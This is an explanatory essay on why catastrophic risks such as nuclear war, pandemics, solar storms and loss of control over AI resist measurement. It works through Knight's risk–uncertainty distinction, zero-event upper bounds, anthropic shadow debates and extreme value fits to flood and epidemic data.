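# Catastrophic risks that cannot be measured, and the hypothetical examples used in place of data

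## What does it mean to say that a catastrophic risk cannot be measured?

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would do harm on a national or global scale. The usual examples are pandemics, nuclear war, large reactor accidents, abrupt changes in the climate and, more recently, the misuse of advanced AI or the loss of control over it. Analysts also use the term tail risk for the chance of outcomes at the rare, severe end of a distribution of losses. Governments and insurers normally ask how likely a danger is and how much damage it would do, and for everyday dangers they estimate the likelihood from records. For the worst catastrophes, there are few or no records. The legal scholar Farber (2022) writes in *Catastrophic Uncertainty and Regulatory Impact Analysis* that this is because some of these events, such as runaway AI, have no precedent, and others, such as global pandemics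 from novel viruses, are extremely rare.

### Road deaths, a risk with a good record

Motor vehicle crashes killed 39,254 people in the United States in 2024. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) estimates 36,640 deaths for 2025, or 1.10 for every 100 million miles driven. These figures appear in NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026), and the agency's data go back to 1975.

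This risk can be measured partly because there are many crashes, and they are similar enough to count together. The encyclopedia entry *Probability and Chance* explains the law of large numbers. If many events are independent and have the same probability, the proportion that happen will very likely be close to that probability. Seven heads in ten tosses of a fair coin would not be surprising, but 7,000 heads in 10,000 tosses would mean something was wrong with the coin. Crashes are not perfectly independent (an ice storm causes many at once), but with tens of thousands of deaths a year, their frequency is still a good guide to the risk.

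It also helps that the process behind the crashes changes slowly. Annual deaths fell by 0.9 to 1.7 percent each year from 2017 to 2019. During the pandemic, they rose by 7.3 percent in 2020 and 10.8 percent in 2021, the largest yearly change since 2014. Even in 2021, a prediction that simply repeated the previous year's total would have been only about a tenth too low.

Finally, people can check the predictions. NHTSA's *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities in 2024* (April 2025) projected 39,345 deaths for 2024. The later count was 91 lower, an error of about 0.2 percent. The projection was easier than a true forecast because the agency made it after the year had ended, from partial counts. Still, the later count would have revealed an error of 20 percent within a year, and the statisticians would have had to fix their method. Their model is empirical because they estimate its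 parameters from observed outcomes and can test its predictions against further outcomes.

Such records take work to produce. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025), a paper on estimating harm from the most advanced AI, uses drug side effects as an example. When a new medicine may damage the liver, doctors already know what liver damage looks like and how much harm it does. The open question is how often the drug causes it, and trials can expose enough patients to find out. It took more than a century to build the shared vocabulary, diagnostic tests and reporting systems that make this possible.

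### Three gaps in the record

The simplest reason a catastrophic risk cannot be measured is that the event has never happened. No AI system has escaped human control and caused a catastrophe, so there are no past cases to count. It is also not obvious whether a rate should be calculated per year, per AI system, or per hour of operation. Engineering knowledge cannot easily replace the missing history. *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management* (2025) attributes the uncertainty partly to the lack of historical data and partly to how developers make these systems, which is by optimizing over enormous numbers of dimensions instead of assembling parts that somebody designed and understands.

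Other catastrophes have happened, but too few times for their probability to be estimated precisely. In 1859 a solar storm, the Carrington event, disturbed the Earth's magnetic field so strongly that people saw auroras as far south as Havana. To estimate the chance of another storm that size within ten years, Riley and Love (2017), in *Extreme geomagnetic storms*, fitted two different curves to the sizes of recorded storms. One curve gave 10.3 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.9 to 18.7. The other gave 3.0 percent, with an interval from 0.6 to 9.0. They add that the results depend crucially on the definition of an extreme storm, the curve, the fitting technique and the data. The record narrows the probability only to between about one chance in 170 and almost one in five.

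The last gap concerns events that nobody has thought to list. No one can give an example, because naming an event puts it on the list, but one can point to areas where such events may exist. Farber quotes the climate economist William Nordhaus, who wants the price of carbon dioxide emissions to include a premium for tipping points (thresholds past which part of the climate system changes abruptly), "including ones that are not yet discovered". Carpenter and colleagues think this gap is especially wide for advanced AI, and so do Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), whose *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* draws on a workshop of 22 experts. Nuclear and aerospace engineers can often specify in advance how a system may fail. Jackson and colleagues argue that this is not true of general-purpose AI, which operates in open-ended settings.

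An analyst who divides 100 percent of the probability among the outcomes on an incomplete list unintentionally gives every other outcome a probability of zero. Adding a line for "something else" leaves room for those outcomes, but the analyst still doesn't know what loss to assign to it. Carpenter and colleagues illustrate this with a standard insurance model, which combines how often events occur with how much each one costs. The insurer can't fill in the cost without knowing something about what could go wrong.

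### Frequency and degree of belief

So far, "probability" has meant a frequency, the proportion of cases in a long series that turn out a certain way. In this sense, the chance of dying per mile driven is a fact about traffic, and an event that doesn't belong to such a series has no probability.

The other common reading treats a probability as a degree of belief, that is, how confident a person is that something will happen. This sounds vague, but the mathematician Bruno de Finetti gave it a sharp definition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* restates in terms of a bet. Take a ticket that pays one dollar if the event happens and nothing if it does not. If three cents is the price at which you would either buy or sell that ticket, your probability for the event is 3 percent. No past cases are necessary, and anyone can name a price for a ticket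 on anything. (The definition does run into trouble with events that nobody could ever verify, as the encyclopedia's *Notes to Interpretations of Probability* concede. A bet on human extinction has a related defect, since the winner could not collect.)

Someone can therefore always produce a number, so "cannot be measured" has to mean that no record can test or correct that number. In *Logic of subjective probability*, Vovk (2023) argues that some subjective probabilities acquire features of objective ones after passing enough tests. He also discusses what he calls Jeffreys's law, the result that two forecasters who both succeed must issue similar forecasts. Weather forecasters who disagree about rain, for example, will find out fairly soon who is wrong.

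Suppose that one expert puts the yearly probability of some catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, another puts it at 1 in 100,000, and a century passes without it. The chance of this happening was about 90 percent if the first expert is right and 99.9 percent if the second is, so a hundred years of observation does little to show which expert is right. The catastrophe itself would be strong evidence for the higher figure, but that evidence would come too late to prevent the harm.

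The principle of indifference is the rule that, where we know nothing, we should treat every possibility as equally likely. The probabilities it gives depend on how we divide up the possibilities. If we divide the coming century into "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe", catastrophe gets a probability of one half. If we divide it into "catastrophic war", "catastrophic pandemic" and "neither" (ignoring the chance of both), catastrophe gets two thirds, even though we have learned nothing new. Defenders reply that assigning unequal probabilities would imply knowledge we do not have. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, critics would rather state a range, perhaps from 0 to 1, or no probability at all.

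### Why the missing number matters so much

The usual way to combine likelihood and damage is to calculate the expected loss, which is the probability of an event multiplied by the loss it would cause. If there are several possible outcomes, the expected loss is the sum of these products.

If a loss of $10,000 has a probability of 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is $10, and at 1 in 100,000 it is 10 cents. Few people would worry about the $9.90 difference. For a loss of $1 trillion, the expected loss is $1 billion at the higher probability and $10 million at the lower. Judged by expected loss, a precaution that costs $100 million and removes the danger entirely yields a net gain of $900 million in the first case and a net loss of $90 million in the second. We could not settle this kind of disagreement about probability using the quiet century described above.

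Much also depends on how quickly probabilities shrink as losses grow. In a thin-tailed distribution, they shrink so fast that extreme cases contribute little to the average. Adult height is an example, since adding the tallest person alive to a group of a thousand people would barely change the group's average height. In a fat-tailed distribution, very large values remain probable enough that a few of them can dominate the average. This is true of wealth, and adding the richest person alive to the same group would greatly raise its average wealth. Technical definitions of the two terms vary, and the formulas are better discussed alongside the question of what we can learn about larger disasters from smaller ones.

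Estimates of solar storm risk depend on which curve is used to extrapolate. The popular figure of 12 percent per decade comes from a calculation Riley published in 2012. *Updating my risk estimate for the geomagnetic big one*, from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, disputes that figure, mainly because Riley assumed from the start that storms follow a power law, which is a fat-tailed curve. It found that an exponential curve, which has a thinner tail, fit the data better. Both analyses extrapolate from the same kind of limited record.

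### Knight's distinction, and the dispute over it

The economist Knight (1921) supplied the classic vocabulary for this problem in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, where he sorted probability judgments by their basis. One can calculate the chances for a perfect die without throwing it, but one has to collect statistics to find the chance of a fire in a building. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory can only form an estimate. There is "no valid basis of any kind for classifying instances", because no sufficiently similar decisions exist to tabulate.

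Knight called the measurable sort "risk" and the unmeasurable sort "uncertainty". He was interested in business profit, for which risk hardly mattered. A champagne producer who knows what proportion of bottles will burst can treat the breakage as a fixed cost, like labor. Fire insurance does the same for buildings by pooling many owners. Uncertainty cannot be handled this way because there is no group of similar cases to pool.

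He did not think the boundary was sharp. He said that nothing is absolutely unique, so one can always form a class of cases by defining similarity loosely enough. Such a class is now called a reference class, meaning the past cases that someone treats as similar enough to a future event to estimate its probability from their frequency. He also granted that whether uncertainty is measurable makes no practical difference to someone dealing with a single isolated case, and that people facing a unique decision do put a figure on their confidence. But he denied that this figure measures an objective chance.

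A century later, the legal scholar Sunstein applied the idea to government in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* (2024). He defines Knightian uncertainty as a situation in which regulators can identify the outcomes but cannot assign probabilities to them. It is "pure" when they can say nothing about the probabilities, and "bounded" when they can give a range, such as between 10 and 20 percent, but cannot assign probabilities within that range. He uses "ignorance" for situations in which regulators do not even know what kinds of harm they face, so the harmful event may be missing from their list of outcomes. Policy analysts often use a broader term, "deep uncertainty", for situations in which they do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model, the probabilities or the value of the outcomes.

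Many economists have rejected Knight's distinction. Milton Friedman, following the statistician L. J. Savage, held that we may treat people as if they assigned a numerical probability to every conceivable event. Jack Hirshleifer and John Riley called the distinction sterile. They argued that probability is degree of belief and that we never know the true objective chances. Their view has some merit, since a government that declines to spend $100 million to remove a $1 trillion danger has acted as though the probability were below 1 in 10,000, even if its officials say they don't know the probability.

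Sunstein accepts that people's choices imply probabilities, but he denies that this shows the probabilities are known. One could also infer probabilities from how his two Labradors respond to cars and strangers, yet nobody would conclude that the dogs know them. He borrows a better example from the philosopher Jon Elster. A political scientist could surely be persuaded to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is doubtful that anyone would act on it. One might add that a probability inferred from a decision can't help someone make that decision, because it has already been made.

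Experimental evidence also counts against the "as if" claim. In the classic test, which Farber describes, one urn holds half red balls and half blue, and a second holds red and blue in unknown proportions. Most people prefer to bet on the first urn when the winning color is red, which suggests that they think the second is less than half red. They should then prefer the second urn when the winning color is blue, yet they choose the first again. No single probability of drawing red from the second urn fits both choices. A follower of Savage can answer that these people are being irrational, and in a laboratory that may be so. Farber defends them by arguing that outside the laboratory, people who don't know the proportions often don't understand the setup either. For example, the urn may also contain green balls, or the prize may never arrive.

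The case for taking Knight seriously seems stronger here, though it is narrower than his admirers sometimes suggest. Sunstein himself thinks that pure uncertainty is "pretty rare" and that regulators can usually give some range, such as a probability between 2 and 30 percent for catastrophic outcomes from a pandemic or climate change. He treats a narrow range, such as 1.99 to 2 percent, as close to ordinary risk. For catastrophes, this understates the uncertainty if one measures narrowness in percentage points. The range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 is less than a tenth of a percentage point wide, but over that range the expected loss from a trillion-dollar disaster rises from $10 million to $1 billion.

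## What can be inferred from a catastrophe that has never happened?

A century without a catastrophe does little to distinguish one small yearly probability from another, but it is evidence against much higher ones. If the yearly probability were 1 in 10, only about 1 century in 38,000 would pass without a catastrophe. An event-free record can therefore put an upper limit on the yearly probability, and a longer record lowers that limit.

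### The rule of three

Suppose that a catastrophe strikes at random, at a constant average rate of μ times a year, and that t years have gone by without one. Divide those years into n short intervals. The chance of a catastrophe in each interval is about μt/n, so the chance of no catastrophe in any of them is about (1 − μt/n)^n. As the intervals shrink, this approaches e^(−μt).

We reject a rate μ if it would make t years without a catastrophe too improbable, usually less than 5 percent likely. Setting e^(−μt) = 0.05 gives μt = 2.996, so the highest rate we cannot reject is about 3/t. Statisticians call this the rule of three and the result a 95 percent upper bound. For n separate trials without an accident, such as surgical operations, the bound is about 3/n.

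Eypasch (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting keyhole operations without any serious complications. In the published series that Eypasch checked, no patient had died or lost a limb because of an injured blood vessel. Under the rule, the rate of such injuries could still have been as high as 0.4% to 12%, depending on the series. The higher figure comes from a series with fewer operations and doesn't mean those surgeons were worse.

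The calculation gives an upper limit on the rate but no lower limit, because a record with no catastrophes becomes more probable as the rate falls and is most probable at a rate of zero. So the data alone give only two estimates, zero, which hardly anyone believes, and an upper limit that depends on how long people have been watching.

*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) shows how widely estimates of a risk can vary when the event has not yet occurred. In its example, an old contrast agent that radiologists inject causes a serious reaction in 15 of every 10,000 patients, and a new agent has caused none in 167. The best-fitting risk for the new agent is zero, and the rule of three gives a ceiling of 1.8 percent, which is 12 times the risk of the old agent. An estimate between the two requires a prior, which is a judgment about how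 probable each possible rate was before seeing the data. If the prior is that the new agent probably resembles the old one and is 95 percent likely to be less than five times as dangerous, the estimate is 0.022 percent.

That last figure depends mostly on the data for the old agent, and an unprecedented catastrophe has no comparable predecessor. Analysts sometimes hope to avoid the problem with a "noninformative" prior, one that is supposed to add nothing to the data. Winkler and colleagues found that the standard priors of this kind give very different results when the count is zero. In the contrast-agent example, the level that the risk has a 95 percent chance of being below ranges from almost zero to 1.8 percent, depending on the prior.

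Using the ceiling as a cautious estimate can make a danger look less likely. The daughter of one of the three researchers was the first newborn to test positive in a screening program for rare metabolic disorders, after about 13,000 correct negatives. If the ceiling is used as the test's false-positive rate, her chance of having the disorder is 1.8 percent. With the researchers' own estimate of the rate, her chance is 5.3 percent, about three times as high.

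With catastrophes, the distortion depends on the age of the danger. Ten event-free years give a ceiling of 26 percent on the annual probability, and 80 give 3.7 percent. An official who multiplied these ceilings by the same loss would rank the newer danger as seven times worse, only because it had been observed for less time. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* points out that the pessimism compounds when several ceilings are combined.

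### Eighty years without a nuclear war

The United States used nuclear weapons against Japan in 1945, when no other country had any. There has been no nuclear war in the roughly 80 years since. Martin Hellman, an engineer who writes on nuclear risk, compares each year to the toss of a coin that lands heads if a nuclear war breaks out. When he wrote, the coin had landed tails 66 times in a row, which makes the chance of heads hard to estimate.

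By the rule of three, eighty years without nuclear war are consistent with any constant risk up to about 3.7 percent a year. The chance of going that long without one is 5 percent at that level, 20 percent if the risk is 2 percent a year, 45 percent if it is 1 percent, and over 99 percent if it is 1 in 10,000. Hellman concedes in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* (2021) that we cannot tell 1 percent a year from 2 percent, but he insists that we can still set bounds. A risk of 1 percent a day, for example, would make war almost certain within a year. He also considers 10 percent a year almost surely too high. At that level, the chance of eighty years without nuclear war would be about 1 in 4,600.

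He believes that one can also bound the risk from below. He may be right, but the lower bound has to come from evidence other than the absence of nuclear war, such as a study of crises and false alarms. The years without one are compatible both with almost no risk and with a 31 percent chance of nuclear war in the next decade.

Waiting for more data is impractical. Showing by the same standard that the risk is below 1 in 10,000 a year would take about 30,000 event-free years, roughly six times the length of recorded history. Engineers can sometimes shorten the wait by pooling data from similar machines, because a thousand of them build up 30,000 machine-years in three decades. Pooling isn't possible for nuclear war because there is only one world to observe.

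### Two hundred thousand years of human survival

The record for natural dangers is much longer. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019), in *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, used it to put an upper limit on the chance that asteroids, volcanoes, disease or any other natural cause will wipe out humanity. Survival time reflects every natural hazard our ancestors faced, including those nobody has identified, whereas listing the hazards and adding up their probabilities might miss some.

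The researchers infer from Ethiopian fossils about 195,000 years old that *Homo sapiens* has existed for some 200,000 years. They assume a constant extinction rate, so the probability of surviving this long is again e^(−μt). They then compare each candidate rate with a rate of 1 in 100 million a year, which makes survival to the present almost certain. The bound depends on how poorly a rate must do in this comparison before they discard it.

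Humans have survived for 200,000 years, and the limit this puts on the annual risk of extinction depends on how much certainty we want. If we discard any rate that makes our survival less than a tenth as likely as a very low rate does, the annual risk is below 1 in 87,000. For near certainty, we can discard only the rates that make it less than a millionth as likely, and the bound weakens to 1 in 14,000. The 5 percent standard used in the rule of three would give about 1 in 67,000.

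The choice of starting point matters too. The table converts the study's rates into annual odds.

| Start of the record | Years survived | Bound at a cut-off of 1 in 10 | Bound at 1 in 100 | Bound at 1 in 1 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern humans, Ethiopian fossils | 200,000 | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 43,000 | 1 in 14,000 |
| Modern humans, Moroccan fossil | 315,000 | 1 in 137,000 | 1 in 68,000 | 1 in 23,000 |
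| Split from the Neanderthals | 588,000 | 1 in 255,000 | 1 in 128,000 | 1 in 43,000 |
| Origin of the genus *Homo* | 2 million | 1 in 870,000 | 1 in 430,000 | 1 in 140,000 |

The last row is the least convincing because it treats two million years as unbroken survival, although *Homo erectus*, the Neanderthals and other members of the genus died out during that time. The first row fits well with other evidence. Fossils suggest that a typical species in the human family lasted 620,000 years, or 970,000 after a correction for gaps in the fossil record, and the highest estimate for mammals that the researchers cite is 1.8 extinctions per million species-years. All these figures imply risks well under 1 in 87,000 a year.

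These bounds apply only to extinction. A natural disaster that killed half of humanity could be far more common, because our ancestors could have lived through several. The eruption of Toba in Indonesia 74,000 years ago was the most severe of the past two million years, and people in southern Africa seem to have thrived before and after it.

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues also exclude nuclear weapons, man-made climate change and every other risk that our ancestors did not face, because our ancestors' survival is no evidence about those risks. The bound holds only for risks that have stayed constant or fallen, but it still gives some information about natural risks that modern life has made worse. Anyone who claims that natural disease has more than a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of causing extinction must also believe that modern conditions, such as air travel, have multiplied the old risk by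 at least 14, or by at least 870 on the tightest bound.

The researchers suspect that the man-made risks are larger. President Kennedy put the odds of nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even. They calculate that if one nuclear war in a thousand led to extinction, the risk that year was more than four times their weakest bound. This is suggestive at best, since Kennedy's odds were a personal judgment and the one in a thousand is an assumption.

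### Do survivors see a biased record?

Humanity's own past cannot include human extinction. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom argue in *Anthropic Shadow* (2010) that this makes the worst disasters look rarer than they are. The "shadow" is the set of possible histories that would have left no one to study them.

In the simplest model by Ćirković and colleagues, a catastrophe occurs with probability P in some period, and humanity survives it with probability Q. If P is one half and Q is one tenth, then out of 1,000 Earths the catastrophe strikes 500, and people survive on 50 of those. People also live on the 500 Earths it never struck, so 550 are inhabited. Only 50 of those 550, or 1 in 11, have the catastrophe in their past, so the true probability is 5.5 times the frequency among survivors. In general the ratio is (1 − P + PQ)/Q, which grows without limit as Q approaches zero. The paper concludes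 that for events certain to kill everyone, we should have "no confidence in historically based probability estimates".

They apply this to asteroid impacts, supervolcanoes, nearby exploding stars and very strong solar flares when the estimates rest mainly on traces found on Earth. Evidence from beyond Earth reduces the problem. Astronomers can count stars and estimate how often one passes close to a planet, and that estimate doesn't depend on Earth having survived. In *How Unlikely Is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) tried to avoid the problem in a similar way, using how late the Earth formed compared with other planets to set a limit on the frequency of cosmic disasters.

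The 2019 extinction study tested its own bounds for this bias. Perhaps it takes a long time for a new species to develop language, writing and science, in which case anyone able to date fossils will necessarily find a long past. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues modeled the arrival of such observers in four ways:

- as one chance step with a constant probability per year
- as one step that becomes more probable over time, for instance as the population grows
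- as a series of chance steps
- as a fixed waiting time with no chance involved

In the first model, the bias is limited. Even if observers normally take billions of years to appear, the bound of 1 in 14,000 moves only to about 1 in 12,000, and the looser one moves from 1 in 87,000 to about 1 in 53,000. This is because, when the extinction rate is high, the few species that produce scientists have to do so quickly. If species typically die out after 1,000 years, those few will look back on about 1,000 years of history, not 200,000.

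The second and third models behave similarly unless early observers are almost impossible. The fourth model assumes that early observers are entirely impossible. If science always takes 195,000 years to develop, we learn very little from having survived for 200,000 years, and the bound no longer holds. The researchers find such rigid timing implausible. People in parts of Africa were making advanced tools and art as early as 164,000 years ago, more than 100,000 years before this behavior became widespread in Europe and western Asia, so the pace of development clearly varied.

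In *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, Thomas (2024) argues that there was no bias to test for. He grants that survivors tend to have had fewer disasters than the true rate would suggest. But survival is also evidence that the rate is low, and he shows that the two effects cancel.

Suppose the inhabitants of one of the Earths above look back on 11 periods and find a single eruption. They know that each eruption had a 90 percent chance of killing everyone, but not whether the chance of an eruption per period is 1 in 2 or 1 in 11. Among worlds that survive, a record of exactly one eruption is about four times as probable if the chance is 1 in 2. This effect worried Ćirković and colleagues. However, a world with that chance has only about 1 chance in 700 of lasting 11 periods, while a world with the lower chance has 39 percent, so survival favors the lower figure by about 280 to 1. Together,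 the record and the survival favor 1 in 11 by 72 to 1. The odds would be the same for a coin that came up heads once in 11 tosses, even though the tosses don't affect whether anyone survives to count them.

Thomas adds a Martian called Jill, who has watched the Earth and would exist whatever happened to it. She sees the same eruptions as Jack, who lives on Earth. Jill can use the Earth's long survival as evidence, and Thomas can find nothing Jack knows about volcanoes that she doesn't. He makes the same objection to the 2019 models. They take it as given that observers appeared at some point, although this is also evidence of a low extinction rate. When he includes this evidence, he gets the original bounds again, even with a fixed waiting time.

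The dispute is about what people may infer from their own existence. Ćirković and colleagues start from a known P and calculate what survivors will see. People who know the record but not P can use this result as a correction only if they treat their own existence as guaranteed, so that surviving gives them no information. In *Against Anthropic Shadow*, Crisford tests this assumption by imagining two guns, one of which fires 999 times in 1,000 and the other once in 1,000. You pick one at random, play Russian roulette and survive. Players who keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, while those who switch do so about once in 1,000. If surviving the first round gave no information, there would be no reason to keep the same gun.

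Thomas himself assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances in the ordinary way, even when the outcome affects how many people will exist. He expects this to be controversial, and some theories of reasoning about one's own place in the world deny it. The choice of theory may not matter much for the Cold War, at least. Taylor (2023), in *Please Do Anthropics with Actual Math*, compares a world where the Cold War had a 99 percent chance of causing extinction with one where it had a 10 percent chance. Under both leading theories, survival favors the safer world by 90 to 1. Crisford could derive an anthropic shadow only by assuming many inhabited planets and comparing ourselves solely with observers at the same stage of their planet's history. In a forum discussion that Rose opened in 2024, two commenters agreed that a restriction of this kind would probably produce a shadow,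 but one of them knew of nobody who had argued for the restriction.

Thomas seems to have the better case, but the disagreement makes little difference to the estimated frequency of nuclear war. If nine out of ten such wars left people able to study the past, the formula of Ćirković and colleagues would raise the estimate by at most 11 percent.

### When the rate changes

A more serious weakness is the assumption of a constant rate. If the rate varies, the probability of seeing no catastrophe depends on the sum of the yearly rates, so the rule of three limits their average, not today's rate. Suppose the risk of nuclear war was about 0.5 percent a year for 79 years and then jumped. The first 79 years add so little to the sum that the rule would still allow a risk of 93 percent in the eightieth year. The reasons for rejecting such a high figure come from knowledge of politics and weapons, not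 from the count of peaceful years.

The old average is still a safe ceiling for the present if the danger has been falling, but it may be too low if the danger has been rising. Over those 80 years, governments built and dismantled thousands of warheads, more countries acquired them, and the warning systems changed several times. Treating all 80 years as repeated trials with the same odds is a choice of reference class that the calculation cannot justify.

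A new technology may have hardly any record to average. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues mention biotechnology and artificial general intelligence (AI that could match people across most kinds of work) as possible sources of future extinction risk. After one year without a catastrophe, the 95 percent upper bound on the annual probability of one is still 95 percent, which rules out very little. If developers then replace an AI system with a more capable one, or give it new tools, that year is evidence about the new system only to the extent that the old and new systems would fail in the same ways and equally often. An analyst who wants to carry the record over needs separate evidence of that similarity.

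## Can smaller disasters reveal the odds of the largest ones?

Many kinds of catastrophe have also occurred on a smaller scale, and counting the years without a catastrophe ignores that evidence. No epidemic has killed a billion people, but dozens have killed thousands or millions. If their death tolls follow a regular pattern, that pattern may continue beyond the largest toll on record. Extreme value theory is the branch of statistics that deals with this kind of extrapolation.

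### How the method works

The theory rests on a result about the values above a high threshold. For a wide range of distributions, the amounts by which these values exceed the threshold approximately follow one family of curves, which statisticians call the generalized Pareto distribution. An analyst can therefore estimate the tail without knowing the rest of the distribution:

1. Choose a threshold u, high enough for the approximation to hold but low enough to leave a reasonable number of events above it.
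2. Fit the curve to those events. Among events larger than u, the share larger than x is (1 + ξ(x − u)/β)^(−1/ξ), where β sets the scale and ξ (the Greek letter xi) sets the shape.
3. Multiply by the share of all events that exceed u. This gives the chance that an event is larger than x, even if x is far beyond anything on record.

The odds of very large events depend mostly on ξ. If ξ is negative, there is a largest possible size. If it is zero, the probabilities shrink exponentially as size increases. If it is positive, the far tail follows a power law, so the chance of an event larger than x shrinks in proportion to 1/x^α, where α = 1/ξ. Events ten times as large are 100 times as rare when α is 2, but only about three times as rare when α is 0.5.

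The mean is the sum of each size multiplied by its probability. When α is 2, each tenfold step up in size adds a tenth as much as the step before, so the total approaches a finite limit. When α is 0.5, each step adds about three times as much as the last, and the total grows without limit. The mean is infinite whenever α is 1 or less. The average of an actual list is still finite, but it tends to keep rising as the list grows, which is a problem for any cost-benefit analysis that needs an expected loss.

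### Sea levels in the Netherlands

Until the mid-twentieth century, Dutch engineers built sea dikes about half a meter above the highest recorded water level. On the night of January 31, 1953, a storm raised the sea at Hook of Holland, near Rotterdam, to 3.85 meters above the national reference level. The flood killed 1,836 people in the Netherlands. The book chapter *The 1953 Great Flood* describes how the government's Delta Committee then chose a dike height of 5 meters there, to protect against a flood with a 1 in 10,000 chance of happening each year. David van Dantzig, a mathematician working for the committee, considered a height of about 6 meters reasonable, and his most pessimistic assumptions gave 6.73 meters. The committee agreed to leave methodological uncertainty out of its report to the minister.

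That uncertainty remained large for decades. According to *An appraisal of the value of simulated weather data* (de Valk and van den Brink, 2025), a 1993 analysis was for many years the standard for designing Dutch coastal defenses. Its 95 percent confidence interval for the 10,000-year water level at Hook of Holland ran from 3.1 to 6.9 meters. The water had already risen above the bottom of that range in 1953.

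Chance alone can produce errors this large. *The Reliability of Extreme Surge Levels* divides 5,336 years of simulated weather into 46 records of 116 years, each about as long as the real record at the northern port of Delfzijl. Estimates of the 10,000-year surge from these records ranged from 4.5 to 17 meters. All 46 records came from the same simulated climate, so they differed only in which storms they contained. The real record gives an estimate of 5.8 meters, but nobody can tell from that record alone whether its years were unusually calm.

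De Valk and van den Brink estimated the shape of the tail from about 8,000 years of simulated weather, and its scale and location from tide gauges. This reduced the uncertainty in the 10-million-year water level by an average factor of 2.4. They trust the simulations to estimate the shape because large North Sea storms arise from well-understood physics. The shape is also correct even if the model makes every storm too strong by the same factor.

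Extrapolating from moderate events to extreme ones assumes that both come from the same process. Waves in shallow water, for example, stop growing once they break, so the pattern among smaller waves does not extend to larger ones. Researchers at KNMI, the Dutch meteorological institute, have asked whether the storms that cause 10,000-year surges might be "superstorms", different in kind from ordinary severe storms.

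### Epidemics with an infinite average

Records of epidemics go back much further than tide records, but they are far less reliable. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2020) lists 72 epidemics that each killed at least about 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median death toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death accounts for 137.5 million deaths, 39 percent of the list's total.

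They set the threshold at 200,000 deaths, which 34.7 percent of the epidemics exceed, and estimated that ξ is 1.62 and β about 1.17 million. This makes α 0.62, so an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. With deaths counted in millions, their estimates imply that the chance of a listed epidemic killing more than a billion people is

0.347 × (1 + 1.62 × (1,000 − 0.2)/1.17)^(−1/1.62) ≈ 0.004,

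or about 0.4 percent.

An α of 0.62 also implies an infinite average death toll, which is impossible because an epidemic cannot kill more people than are alive. Cirillo and Taleb therefore stretch the death tolls with a formula that hardly changes the historical figures (the Black Death rises from 137.5 to 138.7 million) but turns a toll equal to the world's population into infinity. They fit the tail to the stretched figures, then convert the result back. This gives a finite average, which they call the "shadow mean" because it is not directly visible in the data. For epidemics above the threshold, it is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a plain average of 13.9 million.

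The standard error of ξ is 0.52, so a range of two standard errors on either side runs from about 0.6 to 2.7. A value below 1 would mean a finite mean even without the cap. Cirillo and Taleb concede in a footnote that more data could produce such a value, but other checks make them prefer the infinite mean. One check tracks the largest epidemic's share of all deaths as the list grows. With a finite mean, this share should eventually shrink toward zero, but it has not. The estimate of ξ also stayed above 1 when they varied every death toll at random by up to 20 percent, and when they dropped up to seven epidemics at a time.

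They conclude that governments should not compare pandemics with car accidents or falls from ladders, whose yearly totals vary little, and should plan for the extremes instead of the average.

### Another curve for the same epidemics

The physicist Corral (2021), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, refitted the data with a power law and with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve. A log-normal tail eventually falls faster than any power law and always has a finite mean. The log-normal fitted to epidemics is fat-tailed in the loose sense that a few extremes can dominate the average, but not by the definition of Cirillo and Taleb, who use the term only for tails that behave like power laws.

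We can use the two fits to calculate the chance that an epidemic on the list kills more than a billion people. Corral's power law starts at 33,100 deaths, a level that 43 of the 72 epidemics exceed, and has an α of 0.344. The chance is

(43/72) × (33,100/1,000,000,000)^0.344 = 0.597 × 0.0288 ≈ 0.017,

or 1.7 percent.

Under the log-normal distribution, the natural logarithms of the death tolls follow a bell curve with a mean of 10.43 and a standard deviation of 3.60. The logarithm of a billion is 20.72, which is 2.86 standard deviations above the mean, and 0.212 percent of the curve lies above it. But the list includes only epidemics with at least 1,000 deaths. The logarithm of 1,000 is 6.91, which is 0.98 standard deviations below the mean, and 83.6 percent of the curve lies above it. The chance that an epidemic on the list kills more than a billion people is therefore 0.00212/0.836, or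 about 0.25 percent.

The same calculation for smaller epidemics shows where the curves part.

| Deaths | Epidemics on the list with at least this many | Power law | Log-normal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 18 of 72 (25%) | 18% | 21% |
| 10 million | 6 of 72 (8.3%) | 8.4% | 6.8% |
| 100 million | 1 of 72 (1.4%) | 3.8% | 1.6% |
| 1 billion | none | 1.7% | 0.25% |

Both curves are reasonably close to the record up to 10 million deaths, but they differ by a factor of almost seven at a billion deaths, where there is no record. Estimates of solar storm risk depend on the choice of curve in the same way.

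About half of the power law's 1.7 percent comes from death tolls above 8 billion, which are impossible. Excluding them would lower the chance to roughly 0.9 percent. Cirillo and Taleb's formula would instead convert them to epidemics that kill nearly everyone.

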